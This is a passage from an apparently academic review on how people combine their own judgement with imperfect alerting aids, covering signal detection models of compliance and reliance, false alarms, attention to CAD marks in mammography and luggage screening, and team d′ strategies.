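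The results support the team threshold over the two alternatives, but the same order follows from the simpler theory that people dislike false alarms and stop listening to systems that give many. More recent experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* also point to false alarms as a problem. Early warnings that were right 80% of the time sped up the detection of road hazards by about 400 milliseconds when the errors were ones of timing, but equally reliable warnings gave no benefit when the errors included false alarms. Hazards were also more common in one experiment than in the other, so false alarms may not fully explain the difference.

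The two theories make opposite predictions when a false alarm is the worse error, or when signals are rare enough to have the same effect. In the earlier example with λ = 2, the aid's best criterion was 0.69 alone but 0.28 in the team, so the team threshold is more lenient and produces more false alarms. If people still did best with the team threshold, that would support the team model over a general dislike of false alarms. The driving study could not distinguish the theories because its team threshold also produced no false alarms.

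A single threshold may not suit all drivers either. If λ is ½ and the aid has d′ = 1, its best criterion is −0.28 for a person with d′ = 1 and −0.09 for a person with d′ = 2. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, found a broadly similar dependence when 47 people corrected texts with a simulated spell checker. The more helpful of two thresholds depended on both the user's ability and the difficulty of the text. On the easier texts, the more sensitive setting reduced the better users' errors by 30%.

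Participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting they did better with. Gadala and colleagues also cite a 1998 experiment by Lehto and others in which people who could adjust the threshold moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. Designers who want to fit the threshold to the user will therefore probably have to measure each user's performance instead of asking which setting they like.

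## How alerts change the interpretation of evidence

An alert can change a decision even when the person sees the same evidence, because a weaker impression of a threat is now enough. In experiments since the 1990s, people have mostly changed their criterion too little with good aids, and they have often kept responding to useless aids.

### Why a slow response can be the best one

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995), participants did a tracking task while responding to warnings, with bonuses and penalties that rewarded both accurate tracking and quick responses. The experimenters varied the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of warnings that were correct. Responses were quick when the PPV was high and mostly slow when it was low. At moderate to low values, response times formed a quick cluster and a slow one. According to *Decision-making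 and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), most responses were quick at a PPV of 0.39 and above, and most were slow at 0.25, the lowest value tested.

Getty and colleagues found that the slow responses were close to optimal for the payoffs, even though they look like distrust. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a quick response to a real danger earns 30 points more than a slow one, and that interrupting the tracking task to respond quickly loses 10 points whether or not the danger is real. A quick response is then better only if PPV × 30 is more than 10, so more than one warning in three has to be correct. Compared with a slow response, a quick one gains 1.7 points on average at a PPV of 0.39 and loses 2.5 at 0.25. When the PPV is near one in three, the two responses are worth about the same, so it is not surprising to find both.

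A person may respond weakly to alerts because prevalence is low, not because they give the alerts too little weight. Low prevalence lowers the PPV but, in the contingent criterion model, doesn't change how far an alert should move the criterion. To measure the weight a person gives an aid, an experimenter has to compare that person's criterion after an alert with their criterion without the aid.

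### Compliance and reliance as shifts of the criterion

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that trust in a warning system may have two separate parts. Compliance means acting on an alert, and reliance means refraining from action when the aid is silent. They correspond to the two criteria of the contingent criterion model. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, measure each as a distance from the unaided criterion:

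compliance = c(unaided) − c(after alert)

reliance = c(after silence) − c(unaided)

A person who ignores the aid scores 0 on both. If the person's unaided criterion is already the best one, the model gives the best values as

compliance* = ln[H(aid) / F(aid)] / d′

reliance* = ln[(1 − F(aid)) / (1 − H(aid))] / d′

where d′ is the person's own sensitivity.

These formulas also show how false alarms should affect compliance and reliance. Suppose an aid has a hit rate of 0.90 and its false-alarm rate rises from 0.10 to 0.40. For a person with d′ = 1, the best compliance falls from 2.2 to 0.8, but the best reliance falls only from 2.2 to 1.8, because the extra false alarms make an alert much weaker evidence and silence only slightly weaker evidence.

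In practice, reliance (following green cues) and compliance (following red cues) are not fully independent. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012), 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained it. A red or green cue appeared before each image. For two of the four groups, green cues were correct 90% of the time, but red cues were correct 95% of the time for one group and 75% for the other. If reliance depended only on the accuracy of the green cues, it would have been the same in both groups. Instead, the first group clearly relied on the green cues and the second did not, although the cues were equally accurate. In the other two groups, the accuracy of the green cues varied instead, and this had no detectable effect on compliance.

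One proposed explanation, that people notice false alarms more than misses, does not fit this experiment well, because a cue appeared on every trial and participants always learned whether their answer was right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention to alerts anyway, or may be more afraid of causing a miss and so stop relying on the aid as soon as they doubt it for any reason. The payoffs gave participants no reason to fear misses more, since they lost ten points for either error.

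False alarms had a similar effect when participants had a second task. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students tracked a moving target and watched a gauge for failures. One group had an aid that gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials but never missed a failure, so its silence always meant that there was no failure. The participants knew which kind of error to expect. They still tracked worse than participants with a perfect aid, even on trials when nothing was wrong and the aid stayed silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. The false-alarm group's d′eff for detecting failures was 2.04, compared with 2.61 for a group whose aid made 32 misses and no false alarms, and 3.03 for a group with no aid.

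Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. Wickens and Colcombe, however, found that an alert with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task, and they defend setting alerts this way. The imperfect aids in the gauge experiment were wrong on 40% of trials, so its result may not apply to more reliable aids.

### Warnings that carry no information

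In Meyer's 2001 experiment, students did the simulated production task mentioned earlier. Meyer varied the warning light's validity and how close it was displayed to the evidence the students had to judge. The students improved with practice and partly adjusted to the warning's validity, but those with a worthless warning still responded to it at the end of the experiment. They found it especially hard to ignore when the display integrated it with the continuous reading.

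The warning was equally valid in both displays, so a person who had only misjudged it should have responded to it equally in both. Because the display did have an effect, part of the problem seems to be that people have difficulty keeping the warning out of their judgment while reading the evidence next to it.

*Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task* (Maltz and Meyer, 2001) reports contrasting results. Participants saw a green ("safe") or red ("danger") cue before a display of numbers. They tended to ignore worthless and low-validity cues and relied only on highly valid ones. A cue may be easier to disregard when it comes before the evidence than when it is part of it, but the two experiments also used different tasks. According to the model, ignoring the low-validity cues was itself an error, because even a weak cue warrants a small shift.

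Maltz and Meyer also found that merely having cues changed how willing participants were to take risks, a result similar to Meyer and Ballas's. This effect makes compliance and reliance harder to measure. If having an aid makes a person generally more lenient than without one, measured compliance will be too high and measured reliance too low, although their sum is unaffected.

### A good aid, a poor aid and the effect of feedback

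Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students judge from the length of bars whether products were faulty, with help from an aid that was either clearly better or clearly worse at the task than they were. Half the products were faulty. The students gained ten points for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one. After training, they judged 60 products alone, with a mean d′ of 1.79, and later 200 products with an aid. The better aid was right 90% of the time (d′ = 2.6) and the worse one 70% (d′ = 1.05). Half the students learned after each answer whether they had been right.

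The column of best values below comes from the formulas for compliance and reliance, assuming conditional independence.

| | Compliance | Reliance | Best value of each | d′eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good aid, feedback | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Good aid, no feedback | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Poor aid, feedback | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Poor aid, no feedback | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Without feedback, students with the good aid shifted their criterion by little more than half the best amount. They did not do significantly better than without the aid, and they did worse than if they had always followed it. Feedback brought their shifts close to the best values and raised d′eff from 2.0 to 2.5, still slightly below the aid's 2.6. These shifts are rough estimates because the good aid gave only about ten false alarms in 200 trials.

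Students did significantly worse with the poor aid than alone. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that they used it too much and should have ignored it. The second conclusion is inconsistent with the model, in which an aid that is less sensitive than the person still adds information if conditional independence holds. The best use of this aid would have raised d′eff to about 1.98. The students' shifts were also not too large on average, since any steady shift between zero and twice the best value would have left them performing at least as well as they did alone.

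Something other than the size of the shift must have reduced their sensitivity. They may sometimes have just repeated the aid's verdict. Suppose a student with d′ = 1.79 did so on 23% of trials, whatever the bars looked like, and ignored the aid on the rest. This student's d′eff would be 1.60, and both compliance and reliance would appear to be 0.37. The students without feedback came close to this, with a d′eff of 1.60, compliance of 0.5 and reliance of 0.2. Fatigue could also have contributed, because the aided block always came last and was more than three times as long as the unaided one.

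A person can give a weak aid roughly the right weight on average and still perform worse with it than without it, if they rely on it entirely on some trials and ignore it on others.

The experiment also tested a popular theory that people decide whether to use an aid by comparing their trust in it with their confidence in themselves and going with whichever is higher. On a five-point scale, the students rated their confidence at 3.5 after working alone and their trust in the good aid at 3.4 after training with it, although the aid was far more accurate than they were. They trusted the poor aid (2.5) less than themselves but still used it. Their confidence did not predict how much they used an aid.

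Trust after training correlated with later reliance (r = 0.31) and with d′eff (r = 0.32), but not with compliance. These correlations combine the data for both aids. Students with the good aid trusted it more and relied on it more, which alone could produce a correlation even if trust made no difference among students with the same aid.

### What happens when people know how good the aid is

Someone who underestimates good aids and overestimates poor ones would make both kinds of error. Better information should then correct them.

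Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010), in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, examined which information helps people set and use an aid. In the first of two experiments, 72 students set the threshold of an aid in a simulated factory, then decided whether to produce each item, seeing only the aid's red or green light. They all knew how common faults were and what each error cost. One group also saw the hit and false-alarm rates that a threshold would give. Another saw the predictive values, which are the probability of a fault after a red light and of an intact product after a green one. A third group saw neither.

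The experimenters changed the share of faulty products from 85% to 15% and switched which error was more expensive. The table shows how far the average threshold moved, in units of ln β.

| | Faults become rarer | False alarms become the costlier error |
|---|---|---|
| Best shift | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| Group shown hit and false-alarm rates | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Group shown predictive values | 3.6 | 0.2 |

When faults became rarer, students made about a third of the best shift when given hit and false-alarm rates, and all of it when given predictive values. This suggests that people who know an aid's error rates have trouble working out what its output means at a given prevalence, and that doing the calculation for them helps.

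But the students shown predictive values almost ignored the costs. The second experiment had 57 participants and gave a similar pattern. Many of these students described a rule of thumb, which was to keep one of the displayed percentages at about 95 and the other at about 85. With predictive values on the screen, this rule happens to produce nearly the right shift when prevalence changes, but hardly any when costs change. So the full shift in the table may be due more to this rule than to a better understanding of the aid.

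Manzey and colleagues went further and told people exactly how good an aid was. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students responded to alerts about faulty chemical products while doing mental arithmetic, with no way to check the products. The aid's PPV was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the group. After 100 practice trials, the students' estimates of the aid's errors were mostly close to the real figures, which the experimenters then showed them.

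Students gained as many points for a right response as they lost for a wrong one, so the best policy was to act on every alert if the PPV was above 0.5 and on none if it was below. Most students with the two best aids did act on nearly every alert. In the two groups where most alerts were false, nine students acted on some alerts and two on practically all. Among the students who acted on only some alerts, those with a PPV of 0.3 acted on 47% on average. They could not tell true alerts from false ones, so they could expect to be right about 51% of the time, compared with 70% if they had ignored every alert. The students knew the validity of the alerts, so misjudging it cannot explain this error.

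Telling people about an aid's bias also seems to have had only modest effects. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 adults looked for mines in sonar images with an aid that marked suspicious places. The aid had a d′ of about 2 throughout, but its false-alarm rate was 12% in one block and 24% in another, where it also missed fewer mines. Only one of the two groups was told which setting was in use.

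Participants who did not know the aid's setting became more lenient when the aid did, and their pooled criterion fell from 1.12 to 1.01. The informed group's criterion fell from 1.12 to 1.09, which was not significant. Knocton and colleagues interpret the larger change as a sign of over-reliance on automation, but it was small compared with the 0.49 shift expected from someone who always obeyed the aid. If misses and false alarms were equally serious, a person with d′ = 2 who made the best use of both settings would shift by about 0.05. Both groups' shifts were much closer to this value than to 0.49.

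Informed participants trusted the aid more, but the information had no significant effect on their sensitivity. Both groups were less sensitive with the lenient setting than in their second block without the aid. The instructions may have weakened the test. They described 12% and 24% as shares of all trials, although the figures applied only to images without a mine. As printed in the article, they also stated that the aid might detect fewer mines at the setting with more false alarms, when it detected more. This could have made informed participants more cautious about the lenient setting.

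### Distrust, effort and reluctance to move

Distrust after visible errors could explain why people underuse good aids and why false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance. The experiment with feedback is evidence against distrust as the main cause. Feedback exposes every error the aid makes, so if visible errors caused the underuse, feedback should have reduced people's use of the good aid. Instead, compliance and reliance rose, and rated trust did not change significantly. Feedback also shows people their own errors, which may have mattered more. In the mine experiment, doubling the false-alarm rate had no significant effect on trust, but participants got no feedback in the test blocks and, as novices, may have overlooked many of the errors.

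Distrust also doesn't explain why people respond to worthless warnings, but a wish to save effort might. Following an aid is easier than studying the evidence, so a tired or busy person may accept its output without much regard for how good the aid is. If so, we would expect people to rely on an aid more when the task is harder.

Botzer, Meyer and Parmet (2013) tested this prediction in two experiments, reported in *Mental effort in binary categorization aided by binary cues*. Participants judged items as intact or faulty from patterns of light and dark areas. They reported less effort with highly valid cues than without cues, but cues of medium validity did not reduce reported effort. They also responded more strongly to highly valid cues than to cues of medium validity. Lowering the contrast to make the task more demanding did not strengthen their response to either.

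People may also use the saved effort elsewhere. In *Effects of cues in a binary categorization task on dual-task performance* (2016), participants combined a quality-control task with a tracking task. Cues reduced their overall mental workload, but participants reported working just as hard.

Workload can still matter when looking at the evidence takes time away from something else. In the later experiments by Manzey and colleagues, participants ignored far fewer alerts when they could check whether an alert was correct. Making the check more laborious did not change this, but adding another task did. Saving effort therefore seems to affect whether people look at the evidence more than how they weigh it afterwards.

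A general reluctance to move a criterion fits the largest number of results. Even without an aid, people shift their criteria too little when prevalence or payoffs change. The students who set thresholds in the factory also adjusted too little for costs, although they could see the costs and had no aid to distrust at that point. Meyer and Ballas's finding that criteria move quickly at first and then hardly at all fits too. However, reluctance alone cannot explain why people shift their criteria in response to worthless warnings, since a reluctant person should find it easy to ignore them.

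Both errors would follow if people gave every aid a middling weight and adjusted it too little for the aid's actual quality. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people may do this because they see the aid as a teammate, and so feel they should take some of its advice and also contribute something themselves. They cite a study of advice between people, in which experts accepted about 20% of novices' advice, while even novices took no more than 40% of the advice they were offered. The teammate idea would explain why participants who know an aid's validity still follow some of its poor alerts, which neither distrust nor misjudged validity can explain. It remains a guess made after the fact. One way to test it would be to change who is responsible for the decision while keeping the aid and the information about it the same. If people are trying to be good teammates, the weight they give the aid should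 change.

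## How alerts change where and how long people look

The team model assumes that an alert changes a person's criterion but not their ROC curve. This is reasonable when the evidence is a single gauge reading, which looks the same whether or not a warning light is on. The assumption is less safe with an X-ray image, because a person sees only a small part of the image sharply at any moment and has to decide where to look next and when to stop. If an alert affects those decisions, it changes the evidence the person collects.

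### Three mechanisms and their effect on the curve

Many aids draw a box or circle around a suspicious place. The mark attracts attention, so the person inspects that place more closely and the rest of the image less. The ROC curve should then rise for targets inside the mark and fall for targets outside it. Suppose a screener finds 70% of threats without an aid, but with one finds 85% of marked threats and 50% of unmarked ones. The overall hit rate then improves only if the aid marks more than 57% of threats.

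Attention to marks also makes the screener more likely to miss the same threats as the aid. The aid in this example marks 80% of threats. If the screener's hit rate were 70% for marked and unmarked threats alike, 6% of threats would be missed by both. The shift of attention raises this to 10%. The errors of screener and aid are therefore not conditionally independent, even if the screener's unaided errors were independent of the aid's.

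An alert can also change how long people search before they give up. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) note in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* that people don't clearly remember where they have looked and rarely manage to check everything. A screener with d′ = 2 and an unbiased criterion has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16. If this screener gives up on 30% of bags before reaching the decisive part of the image, and clears those bags, the rates fall to 0.59 and 0.11. The measured d′ drops to 1.45 and c rises from 0 to 0.50. Quitting early therefore looks like lower sensitivity combined with a stricter criterion. The screener can't recover the lost hits by becoming more lenient, because they have no evidence about the parts they never inspected. Searching longer after an alert has the opposite effect.

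The third mechanism is that the person still looks when the aid is silent, but less carefully, which lowers only the person's ROC curve for those cases. For example, a person and an unbiased aid might both have d′ = 1, with signals in half the cases. If the person always looks with equal care and uses the best criteria, the team is right 74% of the time. If the person's d′ drops to 0.5 when the aid is silent, the team is right 72% of the time, which is hardly better than if the person never looked in those cases.

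Eye tracking can help distinguish quitting a search early, where the person never looks at the missed target, from careless inspection, where the person looks at the target but does not recognize it.

### Better inside the mark, poorer outside it

A mark also carries information, so people may report more targets inside it only because they have lowered their criterion there. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) describes a 1993 experiment by Krupinski and others in which radiology residents looked briefly at chest X-rays with a circle around one region. The target was in the circled region on half the trials, so the circle gave no useful information about whether a tumor was there. The residents still distinguished tumors from other structures better inside the circle, and they detected fewer tumors outside it. This is good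 evidence that a mark alone can change sensitivity.

Other studies that Kneusel and Mozer review show when aids make detection worse overall. Radiologists improved with an aid that marked 90% of targets and made one false mark in every two images. With less accurate aids they did worse than with no aid, mainly because they missed more unmarked targets. In another study, a mark in the wrong place led to twice as many misses as no mark. In a laboratory search for a letter T among Ls, eye tracking confirmed that marks narrowed the area people searched.

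People may also concentrate on marked places by choice. In *Effects of cues on target search behavior* (2015), participants judged 25 items in a grid as intact or faulty, sometimes with imperfect cues. They looked mainly at the cued items and tended to look at them longer, and their decisions improved. The researchers attribute this to a strategy of focusing on suspected areas.

People sometimes look at a cancer outside a mark and still miss it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports an experiment in which a wrongly placed mark made participants more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass. They had found the mass, so the mark elsewhere seems to have affected their judgment of it.

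### Graded highlighting

Kneusel and Mozer suspected that the all-or-nothing box caused part of the problem, and tested shading that grew stronger with a classifier's confidence that a target was present. In their most realistic experiments, participants searched gray satellite images for a McDonald's restaurant with help from a neural network, whose output appeared as either red boxes or red shading of varying strength.

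In one experiment, 90 people could give up searching whenever they wanted. Without highlighting, they found 44% of the restaurants, compared with 63% with boxes and 71% with shading. Shading also helped people find restaurants that the network had rated below 50%, which the boxes did not mark. Contrary to the earlier studies, boxes did not make people miss more of these restaurants than they did without highlighting.

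When an image contained no restaurant, participants searched it for 11.3 seconds with shading, 9.6 seconds with boxes and 9.4 seconds without help. Some of the advantage of shading may therefore come from a longer search.

In the last experiment, another 90 people gave one answer per image and learned only afterwards whether it was right. This allowed Kneusel and Mozer to count false alarms and calculate d′.

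| | Hit rate | d′ from pooled data | Mean d′ of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 0.18 | 1.90 | 2.07 |
| Boxes | 0.29 | 2.49 | 2.45 |
| Graded shading | 0.34 | 2.70 | 2.60 |
| Network alone | – | 1.97 to 2.19 | 2.08 to 2.20 |

A d′ of 1.90 is possible with a hit rate of only 0.18 because these values refer to single places, not whole images. Kneusel and Mozer treated each image as 100 separate places and converted the false-alarm rate accordingly:

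F(place) = 1 − [1 − F(image)]^(1/100)

If each image is treated as 100 possible places, someone who picks a wrong place in 30% of empty images has a false-alarm rate of 0.0036 per place. The choice of 100 affects the size of d′ but, according to Kneusel and Mozer, not comparisons between conditions.

Both kinds of highlighting increased false alarms, but the hit rate rose enough to raise d′ above that of the person or the network alone. The advantage of shading over boxes was less certain. Each person saw only 12 images per condition, and the difference in individual d′ was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

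Shading also gives people more information than boxes do, since it preserves the strength of the network's evidence. The experiments can't show how much of its advantage comes from this extra information and how much from guiding attention more gently.

### When people stop searching

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites a laboratory study in which the miss rate was 7% at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% and 30% at 1%. This is partly because people adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a target, but they also seem to stop searching sooner. Eye tracking supports this, since people make fewer eye movements when targets are rare and more often never look at the target.

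Silence from a good aid should have the same effect, because it also makes a target less likely. If one image in ten has a target, and the aid has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, the chance of a target when the aid gives no alert is about 1%. A person who searches for less time when a target is less likely will stop early on the images where the aid may have missed one.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how much of an X-ray image people inspect with and without an aid. In the study, 45 novices saw each bag for a fifth of a second and then uncovered it piece by piece by moving a small window with the mouse. The study did not track eye movements, so it shows which parts people inspected but not where their eyes rested. The aid gave a single red or green signal for the whole bag, without marking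 where a threat might be. It gave an alert for 29 of every 30 bags containing a threat and 8 of every 30 harmless bags.

With the aid, participants stopped sooner on harmless bags and uncovered less of them. Harmless bags normally take longer than bags with a threat, because finding a threat ends the search. The aid reduced this difference from 2.8 to 2.3 seconds, and the difference in the area uncovered from 22 to 18 percentage points. Sensitivity did not change significantly. The criterion became slightly more lenient, from −0.10 to −0.20, and the share of correct answers fell from 88.3% to 86.3%.

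This fits the idea that people search less when the aid is silent, since it was silent for most harmless bags. However, Rieger and colleagues compared harmless bags with threats, not silence with alerts. The aid also missed only two threats per participant across the experiment, too few to show how much a shorter search reduces detection when the aid misses a threat.

An aid can make people stop looking sooner and still improve their accuracy. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), participants steered a ship on a screen and tried to work out which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing it. They could answer at any time or make more moves to gather evidence. When an aid highlighted the most suspicious ship, participants answered sooner and were right more often, although still less often than they could have been. In this task, the aid's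 evidence improved accuracy more than stopping early reduced it.

### Showing marks at once or after a first look

If marks distract people from the rest of the image, delaying the marks should help. Kunar tested this with students who looked for cancers in mammograms, 10% of which contained one. The aid marked 60 of every 100 cancers correctly. It marked the wrong place for another 20 and showed nothing for the last 20. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images.

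In the first experiment, marks either appeared automatically with the image or were available on request after a first answer.

| | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic marks | 26% | 30% |
| Marks on request | 32% | 17% |

Participants asked for the marks on only 34% of trials, and no more often when there was a cancer than when there wasn't. The drop in false alarms probably came from this low use, since participants saw fewer wrong marks. When they did ask for marks, wrong marks on healthy images led to even more false alarms than wrong marks shown automatically.

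The effect on signal detection measures is less clear. Kunar found no overall difference in d′ and a slightly stricter criterion with automatic marks, but the overall error rates in the table imply that automatic marks made people more lenient: c calculated from them is −0.06 with automatic marks and 0.24 with marks on request. Kunar calculated the measures separately for correct marks, wrong marks and no marks, and the stricter criterion came mainly from the trials with wrong marks. The error rates are more reliable here, though many participants in this experiment answered implausibly fast, and Kunar had to discard 14% of the data.

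In the second experiment, participants always saw the marks after their first answer and could then change it. They missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when marks appeared automatically, and false alarms did not differ significantly. The improvement came from images with a mark in the wrong place, as the attention account predicts. When the mark was correct, however, delaying it raised misses from 6% to 11%. Kunar suggests that people may have stuck to their first answer.

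Participants did not have to point to the cancer, so some of the extra hits could have been guesses prompted by a wrong mark. But such guesses should also have increased false alarms on healthy images with a mark, and those did not rise. Kunar again found a more lenient criterion and no overall change in d′ with delayed marks, and calls these results puzzling given the error rates.

Delaying the marks can also change how people search before the marks appear. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people who expected marks later looked at less of the image beforehand than people who had no aid. Performance before the marks appear is therefore not a pure measure of unaided performance.

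### Person, machine and team in one ROC graph

*Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, which compared aided and unaided people with a neural network's ROC curve, also used eye tracking. The 120 observers looked for armed people in computer-generated scenes of 20 people, up to three of whom were armed. The network put a red box around people it classified as armed and a blue one around the others. The researchers divided the observers by whether their hit rate in the first session was above or below the network's.

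| | d′ without the network | d′ with the network |
|---|---|---|
| High-sensitivity observers | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| Low-sensitivity observers | 2.42 | 2.62 |
| Network alone | 2.78 | |

Only the high-sensitivity observers beat the network, partly because people were sorted into groups by how they had compared with it. The gains from the network are also uncertain, because d′ did not differ significantly between groups that did and did not have its help in the second session.

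With the network's boxes, observers found targets sooner, usually looking at one by their third fixation (a pause of the eyes on one spot). The share of targets they never looked at did not fall significantly, however. Low-sensitivity observers also spent less time on each image with the network's help, so they may have used it partly as a replacement for their own search.

The network was typical of its time, and the researchers considered an imperfect network ideal for dividing the observers by sensitivity. A better detector would have put more people in the low-sensitivity group, so the result doesn't show what kind of person can outperform a detector today.

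### Radiologists with current AI

In studies from 2025 and 2026, marks consistently held readers' attention, but the findings differ on whether readers neglected the rest of the image. For *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI support, the radiologists' mean area under the ROC curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Their total reading time hardly changed, but they looked at the cancers for longer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) and their gaze covered less of the breast (9.5% instead of 11.1%).

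This is the same pattern as in the older studies, but with a clear overall gain. Gommers says in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that low AI scores seemed to let radiologists move quickly through normal cases, while high scores prompted a second look. If the AI rarely misses a cancer, a narrower search causes few additional misses.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) chose cases that would reveal any harm from using AI. Ten British screening readers judged 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, with it. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their fixations per second on these cases also fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44.

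Reduced searching probably explains only part of the result. On 14 cancer-free cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Their tendency to report cancer, measured in z-scores, fell by 0.83 on the missed cancers and by 0.53 on the wrongly marked cases. Readers may therefore have required stronger evidence to report cancer throughout the second round, with the absence of AI marks on the missed cancers adding a smaller effect. The AI was also wrong on nearly half the cases in this test, far more often than it would be in ordinary screening.

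In a pilot study, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes from a simulated aid. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists' eyes reached it 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. The session with boxes always came first, so they may have read faster without boxes simply because they had had more practice.

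Reading times offer more evidence about how much effort readers make when the AI raises no alert. In German breast screening, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports a median reading time of 16 seconds for examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those it had left unclassified. The study had no reading times without AI for comparison, and easy images may take less time anyway. *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* compares reading with and without AI for three-dimensional breast images. AI shortened reading by 11% overall and by 30% for the images with the lowest scores. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, AI likewise saved more time on cases without cancer (18 seconds) than on those with it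 (11 seconds).

When readers spend less time on an image, they can also miss more. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the mean reading time from 21 to 13 seconds, while sensitivity fell by 7% and specificity rose by 28%. Ending the search early would produce fewer hits and fewer false alarms in less time, but a stricter criterion could produce the same changes.

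### Whether people have a second curve after an alert

Papastavrou and Lehto's six participants seemed to have one ROC curve after an alert and another after silence. The experiment with uninformative circles strongly supports separate curves for aids that mark a place, with one curve for marked places and one for the rest of the image. The evidence is weaker for alerts about the whole case, because participants in the luggage experiment changed how much they searched but their overall sensitivity did not change measurably.

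A single ROC curve can account for even a large increase in misses when the aid gives no alert. Matsumoto and colleagues published enough detail to compare each radiologist's answers to the same images with and without the aid. The table covers the 60 images on which the aid showed no box, 12 of which had a lesion. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the published percentages with the log-linear correction.

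| | d′ without aid | d′ with silent aid | c without aid | c with silent aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Radiologist 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Radiologist 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Radiologist 2 found eight of the 12 lesions without the aid but only two when the aid gave no alert. A stricter criterion is enough to explain the extra misses, without assuming a failure to search, because d′ did not fall and the radiologist also gave far fewer false alarms. Radiologist 1 may have lost sensitivity, but with 12 lesions the difference between two values of d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.6.

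The original explanation for two ROC curves was that people look more carefully after an alert. The newer studies also suggest that people detect less outside the areas an aid marks and when it gives no alert. These losses would make a team perform worse than the standard construction predicts.

The construction can accommodate two fixed curves, but it is harder to allow for curves that change with the quality of the aid. Radiologists' curves seem to change in this way, since accurate marks help them and inaccurate ones harm them. A designer who lowers the aid's threshold to catch more signals also produces more false marks, which may change how people search. Curves measured at one threshold may then give the wrong prediction for another, so the designer would have to test people at each threshold under consideration.

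## How close aided people come to the best possible performance, 2017 to 2026

A person can do better with an aid than without it and still miss most of the benefit it could provide. Measuring how much they miss requires an estimate of what the person and the aid could have achieved together. In 2017, Bartlett and McCarley measured each participant's unaided d′, calculated the team d′ that each of seven strategies for using the aid would produce, and compared these predictions with the d′ the participant reached with the aid. The predictions had no parameters that the researchers could adjust afterwards to fit the data.

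### Seven strategies for the same pair

The third column of the table shows the strategies applied to an unbiased person with d′ = 2 and an unbiased aid with d′ = 3, much like the average pair in the experiments. The last column shows how far the predictions exceeded the participants' actual aided d′, averaged over the three experiments.

| Strategy | How the pair reaches its answer | Team d′ in the example | Prediction minus actual d′ |
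|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | The person combines both members' full evidence, weighted by d′ | 3.61 | 1.00 |
| Equal weighting | The person combines both members' full evidence with equal weights | 3.54 | 0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | The person uses the best criterion for each of the aid's verdicts | 3.27 | 0.69 |
| "Either" rule | The answer is "signal" if either member says so | 3.09 | 0.46 |
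| Better member decides | The more sensitive member settles every case | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | In a disagreement, the person follows the aid with a probability equal to its accuracy | 2.91 | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | In a disagreement, the person follows the aid half the time | 2.42 | −0.27 |

The first two values are √(2² + 3²) and (2 + 3)/√2. Both strategies need an aid that reports how strong its evidence is, while the other five need only its decision.

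Probability matching and the coin flip are two versions of one strategy. If the person gives way in a disagreement with probability R, the team's hit rate is

H(team) = R × H(aid) + [1 − R] × H(person)

and the false-alarm rate follows the same formula. R is 0.5 for the coin flip and 0.93 for probability matching with an aid that is right 93% of the time. Psychologists know probability matching from simple betting tasks, in which people often choose each option about as often as it wins, although they would win more by always choosing the better one.

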